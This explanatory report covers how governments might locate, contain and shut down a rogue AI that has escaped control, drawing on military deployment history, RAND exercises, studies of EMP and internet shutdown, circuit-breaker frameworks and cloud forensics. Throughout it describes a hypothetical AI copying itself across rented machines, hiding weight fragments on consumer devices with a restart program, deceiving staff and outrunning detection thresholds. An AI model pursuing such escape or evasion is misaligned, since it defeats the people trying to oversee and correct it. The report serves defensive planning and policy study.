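The 18 hours run from notice to take-off. The flight from North Carolina to Germany takes about nine more, so a battalion could be on the ground there roughly 27 hours after notice if the German government agreed. Landing without its agreement would be an invasion. Paratroopers can also jump onto a site that has no runway, but they arrive with few heavy weapons. They could take a data centre from its security guards but would struggle to hold it against a national army.

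### The Gulf in 1990

Operation Desert Shield, the American-led defence of Saudi Arabia, gives a sense of how long a large force needs:

| Date | Days after the invasion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | 0 | Iraq invades Kuwait |
| 6 August | 4 | King Fahd agrees to admit US forces |
| 7 August | 5 | President George H. W. Bush orders the deployment |
| 8 to 9 August | 6 to 7 | The first fighters and paratroopers arrive |
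| 25 August | 23 | A Marine brigade with tanks is ready to fight |
| 27 August | 25 | The first ship arrives with a heavy Army division's equipment |
| 8 November | 98 | Bush announces reinforcements for an attack |
| 17 January 1991 | 168 | The air war begins |
| 24 February | 206 | The main ground attack begins |

For the first four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States had forces but no permission to base them in Saudi Arabia. The first forces landed within about two days of getting it. The paratroopers would have had little chance against Iraqi tanks, and some called themselves "speed bumps". Their value was largely political, because an Iraqi attack on Saudi Arabia would now have meant war with the United States.

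The 168 days are not a minimum, because Bush decided only in November to assemble a force that could attack, and the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January to leave. But some reinforcements were still arriving after the bombing started. By then the United States had roughly half a million people in the region. The build-up against Iran in 2026 took only 30 days, partly because it consisted mostly of ships and aircraft, without a land army on that scale.

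### Ships, reservists and borders

Troops can fly, but most heavy equipment goes by sea. In 1990, an Army heavy division had more than 200 tanks, and the largest US transport aircraft could carry only one or two at a time. The Army therefore sent its first heavy division to the Gulf from Savannah, Georgia, on fast cargo ships. The voyage of about 8,700 nautical miles takes 13 days at 27 knots, not counting loading. One ship broke down in the Atlantic, which delayed part of the division's equipment by weeks.

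The Marines had shortened this stage years earlier by keeping ships loaded with equipment at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The ships sailed to Saudi Arabia while the marines flew from California to meet them at the port. This put a brigade with tanks in the field 18 days after Bush's order. An equivalent for data centres might be a store of tools, cable maps and access cards near the largest sites.

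Calling up part-time soldiers and preparing them to fight can take even longer than moving them. Georgia's 48th Infantry Brigade, a National Guard unit that the Army had planned to send to war with a regular division, reported for duty on 30 November 1990. It trained for three months before the Army certified it as ready on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. Tank combat takes much more practice than guarding a gate. The new response forces can promise a 24-hour response because their task is simpler and their members are chosen and trained beforehand.

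Borders can also delay troops. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross the country to invade Iraq. The equipment of a US division was waiting on ships off the Turkish coast and had to go through the Suez Canal to Kuwait instead. The division did not enter Iraq until April, after Baghdad had fallen.

Friendly countries can also cause delays. The European Union's auditors reported in 2025 that one member state still required 45 days' notice before another's forces could cross its territory. In some countries, a tank on a transporter exceeds the legal weight limit for roads. A small team of technicians with laptops would avoid most of these delays because they can take a commercial flight.

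### NATO's three tiers

NATO leaders agreed a new plan for their forces at a summit in Madrid in 2022. It sorts troops by how soon they would be available:

| Tier | Time until available | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 days | Well over 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 days | About 200,000 |
| 3 | 30 to 180 days | At least 500,000 |

NATO's previous response force had about 40,000 troops at up to 15 days' notice. In 2024 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said members had 500,000 troops at high readiness, well above the 300,000 planned for the first two tiers. These are governments' promises about their own armies, and few outsiders can check them. Most of the troops would also start in their home countries and have to deal with the same trains, bridges and border forms.

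Smaller units can deploy much sooner. NATO activated its response force on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, and French soldiers began arriving in Romania three days later. Romania wanted the troops, and France had a battalion on alert.

The tiers are for a war with Russia, and the numbers are of little use in planning for an AI incident. A government doesn't need 100,000 soldiers to enter a data centre, and it doesn't need NATO's agreement if the data centre is on its own territory. NATO might be more useful for arranging permission in advance. Its members could agree to admit each other's technical teams without notice, as they already let alert fighters cross their airspace.

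### What soldiers could do at a data centre

Soldiers can hold the site, whereas a missile may stop the machines for months but leave surviving disks that someone could carry off. A response force of 500, working in three shifts, could keep about 165 people at the gates, the generators and the cable entrances around the clock. They could also stop an employee from switching the computers back on, whether the AI had bribed or deceived that employee or the owner had lost patience.

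Troops can disconnect a data centre without destroying it if someone shows them how. A large data centre has batteries, generators, several power feeds, and fibre cables that enter at different points. A soldier who cuts the most obvious cable may leave three others working. The officer in charge would need an electrician and a network engineer, preferably from the company that runs the building.

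Troops on the ground can also confirm that a data center is off, which is hard to do from the air. Technicians can walk through the halls, read the power meters and see whether any racks are still running, without relying on software that the AI might have altered. In the Gulf, Amazon needed half a year to learn what had survived in its damaged buildings. In an intact building that had just been switched off, investigators could start copying the disks the same day and look for signs of where else the AI had spread.

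For all these jobs, soldiers may arrive after someone else has started. Washington's police were fighting at the Capitol hours before the Guard got there, and they needed no cabinet member's approval. Police can usually reach a data centre within minutes of a call, and a judge can give them a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The operator's technicians are already inside, know where the switches are, and may have been the ones who noticed the problem.

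The case for sending soldiers is stronger if the owner's guards are armed and hostile, if police are busy because the AI has disrupted emergency services, or if the site is in a country whose own forces can't cope. It is also stronger on the second day, when the people who shut the building down need sleep and others must take over watching the generators.

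## RAND's exercise and study on countering a rogue AI

In 2025 RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise in which officials and analysts responded to a simulated cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. The responses they wanted depended heavily on who they thought was attacking. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examined three ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world, including high-altitude nuclear explosions, but none looked reliable.

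### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND ran the exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The exercise is designed for ten to sixteen players, who act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator chairs the meeting, and the players recommend a course of action.

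The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, about a week later in the game, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

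The scenario writers chose the one-week period, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. In the real cases from summer 2026 that Small Wars Journal (2026) lists, organizations running the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, came forward themselves. A government facing an unexplained attack might therefore find the source fastest by asking every AI company to search its own records.

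### One attack, three incompatible responses

During the first turn, players in every run argued about who had done it, and especially about whether China was involved. Their preferred response changed with the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
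| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Vital partner |

A wrong guess about who was responsible could do more damage than a delay. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in securing the world's networks. If the president had acted on a suspicion of China in the first turn, the players would have begun the second after a week of threatening the country whose help they needed most.

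Worry about further attacks made a hasty decision more likely. Players said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could order such measures in the first hour, without waiting for attribution.

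In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China that had been set up before the crisis. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that they were still developing it on 12 November. A channel alone may not be enough, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking.

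### What the players found missing

Players wanted to shut down only the riskiest robots, vehicles and control systems, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems exist, who runs them and how to quickly reach the companies involved, including foreign manufacturers. Some players wanted shutdown switches built into the hardware, since an attacker might already control the software. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

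They also had no list of what to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. These sectors are whole industries, such as energy and health care, so an engineer told to protect one would still not know what to disconnect.

Many players pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need their help to analyse the attacking model. In one run, players realized that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they planned to use to coordinate the response. Players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for rules of engagement against an opponent that exists mainly as software.

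Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Most of these items are lists, agreements and spare equipment, which take time to prepare and are of little use if work on them starts during the attack. Few are weapons. When players did discuss counterattacks, their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

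### How much weight the exercise can bear

Fifty people played in the four runs, and 17 of them were current or former officials. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one current or former official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones, so the third group's views are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

The scenario also shaped the results. Players had to say how they would respond without knowing who the attacker was, so attribution was almost bound to emerge as a key need. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they had just heard that it was all over the world's networks. Both findings may be correct, but the exercise can't confirm them.

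The exercise did not measure response times. Players could recommend isolating a data centre in one sentence, without having to contact its owner or deal with objections from the owner's lawyers. The exercise was more useful for identifying questions that officials would need answered and disagreements they would have to settle. Rich Girven of RAND describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback into a largely speculative area of policy, which seems about right.

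RAND plans further runs in which players may have better-protected infrastructure or a way to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would give some idea of whether faster attribution changes the decisions. RAND has also used the method with more senior groups. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members.

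In Two Moonshots, another exercise in the series, players had to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person at any intellectual task. RAND reports that players who believed the first to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. How long officials are willing to take over authorization may therefore depend on how much time they think they have, and with a rogue AI they might have no good way of knowing how long that is.

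### The arithmetic of an electromagnetic pulse

Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote the exercise report with three others, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His study tests three of them. He assumes that an AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and he considers only options that could work globally and the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

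A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, causing them to give off a pulse of radio energy. Wires on the ground pick it up like antennas. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

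Buildings weaken the effect considerably. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded. A bigger bomb wouldn't help much, because above a certain size the field barely gets stronger.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak field. The field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. The number of explosions is therefore:

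*Explosions needed = area to cover ÷ area of strong field per explosion*

The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it, or 15 million square kilometres, would take 150 explosions. Covering the contiguous United States, which is about 8 million square kilometres, would take about 80, within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100.

The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next one depends on. Nobody knows how long the gap would have to be. If it were ten minutes and every explosion had to wait for the one before, 150 explosions would take almost 25 hours. Explosions on opposite sides of the world might not interfere with each other, so the total could be much lower. But the first explosion would warn the AI, which might need only minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

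### Four things that would have to be true

Vermeer says the pulse would be a sensible choice only if four assumptions held. The first is that it would damage or disrupt enough equipment, and he sees no practical way of finding out without setting one off. In 1962 the American Starfish Prime test, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out some street lights in Hawaii, but that is poor evidence of how a pulse would affect servers inside a metal-clad building.

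The United States would also need enough warheads of a suitable design and the missiles to deliver them. Vermeer assumes it could cover a fairly small set of targets, such as one country's data centres, but a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.

The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, who would lose much of their electricity, communications and computing just when they needed them. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might end up stronger than its opponents.

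Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. To Russia or China, American warheads exploding over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war, and their leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond. Washington could explain its intentions beforehand, but convincing rivals would take time. The pulse is attractive because one country could use it quickly and alone, but using it that way makes retaliation likely.

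Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If authorities know which sites to attack, he would rather they cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region, which would do less damage and be less likely to start a war.

### Shutting down the internet, or sending software after the AI

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but no country controls enough of it. The largest network companies could make most of it unreachable by withdrawing the routes to their addresses, but nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States.

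The system that turns website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. But many other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day if the root servers were shut down. An AI could also avoid the system by using the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting ten to twenty of the busiest internet exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organize the clean-up without the internet.

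The third option is to attack the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves between machines and use up the computing power that the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising, and they could spread far faster than any soldier or missile could travel. A hunter would also have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever machines it could find. But the tools don't exist yet, and a hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

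Vermeer left out air strikes on computing and power because a cursory look suggested that they would be hard to scale up to the whole world. He also excluded cutting power to individual data centres and dividing up networks, because both are local measures. His bleak conclusion therefore applies to an AI that has already spread everywhere, and is of little use for judging the options against one still running in three known buildings. Even the difficulty of scaling up strikes may have less to do with the supply of bombs than with identifying targets and getting permission to hit them. The American strikes on Iran in February 2026 were numerous, but they were all in one country, against targets that staff had already listed.

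He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis so that local and national responses can be faster. He also stresses prevention, since there may be no good way to deal with such an AI once it has spread.

### Escalation and circuit-breakers

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts with local measures and moves on to broader ones. Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, was one of the reviewers of Vermeer's study. The paper divides incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accidental incident, no AI intends this, but AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee them, or people have come to depend on them too much.

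He wants officials to escalate against an adversary in deliberate steps. Each step needs approval from more senior people and stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers, which act automatically when a measurement crosses a limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown.

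| Severity | Ordered steps against a hostile AI | Circuit-breakers for accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches and speed limits at one site |
| Class 1 | Cutting networks and denying the AI computing power | National emergency shutdowns and network separation |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

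More severe measures still require authorization, through a longer chain. For Class 2 measures against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher wants approval at the highest political level and extremely confident verification, which he admits may not come quickly. He suggests that rules may need to make shutdown the default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. The idea resembles the Soviet Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation.

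Choosing between the two columns also requires knowing the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the kinds apart is very important but leaves detection and verification out of the framework. An overloaded network might look much the same in the first hour whether an AI is attacking it or several harmless programs are competing for it. The practical answer may be to let a circuit-breaker trip in either case and decide on escalation afterwards.

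His threshold for action has a similar problem. He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. That works for a slow accident, but if the damage doubles every hour, officials who wait for the threshold will be too late. They would have to act on a forecast, and they would probably argue about it.

Containment also has to last. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model once restrictions ease. A stock exchange can reopen after a fifteen-minute pause, but the AI could return if a network were reset that quickly. He therefore wants systems to restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

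### The price of acting automatically

A circuit-breaker takes attribution and authorization out of the response time, because people settle both in advance when they choose the limit that triggers it. The remaining time is spent detecting the problem and waiting for the response to take effect. At the Capitol in 2021, approval accounted for most of the delay.

A circuit-breaker doesn't make detection any easier, because it reacts only to what engineers thought to measure. It would have stopped the agent in the Australian Medicare portal only if the agent's behaviour had crossed one of its limits.

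The other difficulty is false alarms, which become common when many machines check often:

*False trips per year = sites × checks per year × chance of a false alarm per check*

If 1,000 data centres each ran a check every minute, and one check in a million gave a false alarm, there would be about 526 false alarms a year, or more than one a day. A real loss of control might happen once in that year or not at all, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm or raise its threshold until it stopped bothering them.

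Engineers could require two sensors to agree, as nuclear warning crews do. If each sensor gives one false alarm in a million checks and they fail independently, a false trip would happen about once in 1,900 years. But the system would miss more real incidents, since two sensors that each catch 90% of them would agree on only 81%. The sensors may not be independent either, because a bad software update, or a rogue AI with access to the network, could affect both.

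People also change their behaviour when they know where the limit is. China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit-breaker in January 2016, and regulators suspended it after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the limit could stop trading. An AI that knew the limit might similarly hurry to copy itself before reaching it.

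Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default, so that an AI cannot escape by disabling it. This is sensible against an AI, but it gives a human attacker an easy way to knock a bank or a hospital offline by tripping the breaker.

Whether the speed is worth these risks depends mostly on the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, then acting on it makes sense when:

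*p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false trip*

With *p* at 1%, the harm prevented has to be more than 99 times the harm caused by a false trip. Disconnecting one data centre for fifteen minutes could easily pass that test if the alternative is a model copying itself to unknown machines. Cutting a country's electricity probably could not, because doing so on a false alarm might kill people. Gruetzemacher also thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, although he allows exceptions with extreme thresholds, in case an AI has already crippled people's ability to respond.

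Circuit-breakers can therefore remove most of the approval delay for small steps that are easy to undo. For a national shutdown, they would replace the risk of acting too late with the risk that a false alarm causes a disaster.

However, governments can reduce the harm from a false trip. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, mainly so that leaders are willing to order a shutdown when they need one. This would also let engineers set lower limits for triggering a shutdown. If a hospital can run for a day without its cloud provider, disconnecting the provider's data centre on a weak suspicion causes the hospital only some extra paperwork. Otherwise, the engineer has to be nearly certain before disconnecting it.

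## Finding and disabling the computers an AI runs on

If a rogue AI were running only in one of the world's largest data centres, officials could look up the site and its owner on a public website. But if copies were running on rented machines in several countries, investigators would have to find each one among other customers' work. With a 95% chance of removing each of 20 copies, they would have only about a 36% chance of removing them all.

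### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. By the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest, all in the United States, have 28% of that capacity:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips |
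|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 5.5% of Colossus 2's.

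A list like this goes out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 megawatts. Military analysts who recheck their targets every three to five years, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's rules reportedly require, would miss most changes at these sites.

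The company that owns a site may not be the one using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. In an emergency, SpaceXAI's staff could cut the power, but they might need Anthropic's engineers to tell them which machines held which model. A single site can also consist of several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, so a strike would need more than one aiming point.

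Much of the world's AI hardware is not on the list. The 86 sites covered in September held an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global capacity at the end of 2025. A government could therefore reach the owners of most AI chips by contacting five companies, though the companies would still have to work out which customers to cut off.

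### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for attacking such sites was meant for use against rival governments. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Other countries would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if everyone expected this, nobody would race ahead. The three men called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

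A country would escalate the sabotage in steps, starting with espionage, moving on to secretly spoiling the rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds intermediate steps, such as assassinating researchers and hiring local criminals to cut cables. Each step is supposed to show the rival how serious the attacker is while leaving time to negotiate.

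All this assumes that the sites are easy to see and damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the sites cost billions of dollars and are too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is also lax. The proposal would deliberately keep some of this vulnerability by discouraging drastic hardening and putting data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

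Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The US did hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mazarr's objection is weaker when there is only one building to hit, but that building would still be in a nuclear-armed country. Delaney notes that China seemingly cannot launch its long-range missiles in a way that shows the US they are not nuclear. A Chinese missile aimed at a data centre in Tennessee could therefore force the US to decide, before it landed, whether to launch nuclear weapons in response.

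Another objection is that buildings reveal little about what is happening inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for modest hardware. Observers counting chips would have missed this advance. They might also see a country stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

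Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race, with or without their proposal, which would at least add inspections and regular talks. They suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no humans involved, as a red line. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years.

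The first reply is only partly convincing. Visibility is a problem in any race, but the threat of attack gives each government a reason to hide what the other needs to see. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. That balance seems hard to maintain, and weak security might also help an AI to escape.

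Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying three personal estimates: 70% that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence, 60% that it then attacks effectively enough, and 60% that the US then backs down.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to protect its AI infrastructure by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. This would make a Chinese attack less tempting, but dispersing data centres would also give a government more places to shut down if it lost control of an AI.

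Deterrence would not affect a rogue AI that had already escaped, but target lists might still be useful. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares data centres to the airfields and missile silos that Cold War planners tracked. In April 2026 Iran threatened to destroy a specific data centre, the $30 billion Stargate site in the UAE, but did not carry out the threat. For a site on a government's own soil, the list instead needs the night manager's phone number and a diagram of the power switches.

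### Copies on rented machines

A rogue AI that had left its original building would be much harder to find. Clancy and Naugle describe a standard cabinet that holds 32 H100 chips and takes up about one square metre of floor. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cabinet could run two copies of a one-terabyte model. No satellite could pick out that cabinet in a hall with hundreds of others. Many such halls have no connection to the leading AI companies. Epoch AI thinks those companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

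Investigators would have to rely on records, and several different organizations hold them:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it shows | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental records | The cloud provider | Which account rented which machines, and when | Renting through a reseller |
| Traffic records | The provider and network companies | Which addresses exchanged data, and how much | Relays, or logs that the company has already deleted |
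| Customer identity | The provider and the payment company | Who opened the account and who paid | A stolen account or card |
| Disks and memory | The provider | Whether the model weights are there | Encryption to which only the customer has the key |

The search would probably start from one known copy. Its traffic might lead to an address at another provider, which could identify the account behind that address and any other machines the account had rented. The payment details might then lead to accounts elsewhere. Each step depends on the one before, so a trail through four providers would take 32 hours if each took eight hours to answer, and 40 days if each took ten days.

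Since August 2026, European law has allowed a prosecutor in one EU country to demand data directly from a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, which includes an imminent threat to life or to critical infrastructure. In the United States, a provider may hand over records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone could otherwise die or be seriously injured. Without such an emergency, investigators need a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data. American providers must also produce data they control abroad, which greatly helps investigators because five American companies own most of the chips.

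Elsewhere, investigators usually have to ask the other government for legal assistance. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That figure is old, and officials would presumably act faster if the case involved a rogue AI, but the process was not designed for emergencies. Investigators can ask a provider to preserve its records while they wait for permission to see them.

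These procedures provide evidence but do not shut down any computers. The fastest way to stop a copy is to persuade the provider to suspend the account for breaking its terms of service, which needs no court and can take minutes. The provider should first save the machine's disk and memory as evidence. It might hesitate to suspend the account, since the AI could be using one stolen from a hospital. An AI would have good reason to steal accounts if it were as short of bank cards and reputable email addresses as Islamic State was.

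Police have some experience disabling networks that span many countries. In January 2021, investigators from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, and in April they used those servers to remove its malware from victims' computers. The operation was well prepared and removed most of the network, but enough people and software remained for criminals to rebuild it by November, with help from the TrickBot network that Cyber Command had attacked the year before.

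### The chance of removing every copy

Suppose investigators find and disable each copy with probability *p*, and that success with one copy doesn't affect the chance of success with another. Then:

*Chance of removing all N copies = pᴺ*

| Chance for each copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
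| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of removing all 20 copies, investigators would need about a 99.5% chance of removing each one, missing no more than about one in 190. At 95% per copy, one of the 20 survives on average. With available machines and a fast link, that copy could become more than 20 again after five doublings, in a little over an hour.

If the surviving copies stayed where they were, a second search would raise the chance of removing all 20 from 36% to 95%. This assumes two independent searches that each catch 95% of copies, and so together miss one in 400. But a copy that the first search missed was probably better hidden than the rest, and it may have moved since.

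The same formula applies to deadlines. If each of 20 providers has a 90% chance of answering within eight hours, the chance that all of them do is only 12%. The first shutdown may alert the remaining copies, so investigators might want to wait until they can disable every copy at once. But they would then have to wait for the slowest provider, and the AI may keep spreading in the meantime.

*N* should count the places that need separate action, not the running copies of the AI. If each copy needs ten chips, Colossus 2 could run almost 150,000 copies, and its owner could stop them all by cutting the power to one site.

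### When failures are linked

The calculation changes a lot if attempts to remove the copies succeed or fail together. Suppose the 20 copies are divided equally among four providers, and each provider has a 95% chance of removing all five of its copies and otherwise removes none. The chance of removing all 20 is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81%. If a single provider hosts all 20, the chance is 95%.

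One copy still survives on average in each of these cases, but the failures are distributed differently. With a single provider, there is a 5% chance that all 20 copies survive, which is almost impossible if the results are independent. Concentrating the copies with one provider therefore raises the chance that all of them are disabled, but also the chance that all of them survive.

One reluctant provider or government can spoil an otherwise good plan. If four providers each have a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all four will is 81%. If one of them has only a 50% chance, the overall chance falls to 43%. Officials would gain more by improving the worst relationship than by perfecting the other three.

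Searches for different copies of the AI can also succeed or fail together if they rely on the same method of recognizing it. For example, engineers who learn that every copy contacts the same address could find all of them quickly, but might lose them just as quickly if the AI noticed and changed its behaviour.

The formula also assumes that investigators know how many copies there are. If there is one that nobody suspects, the chance of removing it is close to zero, and so is the chance of removing all of them. Biologists who count animals have a partial remedy, which compares two separate searches:

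*Estimated total = found by search A × found by search B ÷ found by both*

If one team finds 12 copies of an AI, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different copies, so about four are probably still missing. This method works only if the searches are independent and every copy is about equally easy to find. Neither search would find a copy on a disk in a drawer, which sends no traffic and rents no machines.

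### When removing most copies is enough

Investigators may not need to find every copy at once. If they have a 95% chance of removing each of 20 copies, they have a 92% chance of removing at least 18. That could be enough if the AI needs a lot of computing power to do serious harm, such as by running thousands of hacking attempts at the same time. Providers could then make it harder for the remaining copies to grow by checking every new customer who wants to rent many chips.

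Removing only some of the AI's copies would not be enough if one remaining copy could cause a disaster alone, for instance by controlling a chemical plant. It would also fail in the long run if officials relaxed the restrictions while a copy survived. Partial success is most useful for gaining time for the slower legal requests, so providers should remove the copies with the most computing power first, unless a smaller one controls something dangerous.

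### Machines in other countries

International law generally forbids a government from bombing a data centre in another country, or sending police into it, without that country's consent. Self-defence is an exception, but lawyers would argue about whether it covers software that no government controls. Governments also disagree about whether hacking into a computer abroad violates the other country's sovereignty. A government could plead necessity, but it would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. Cutting the power to a foreign city would probably fail that test.

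Getting the host country's consent is usually faster and safer than acting without it, because the local police can go to the provider in person. Around 80 countries belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to have a contact point available 24 hours a day. China is not a member, so the United States would need another way to contact its government.

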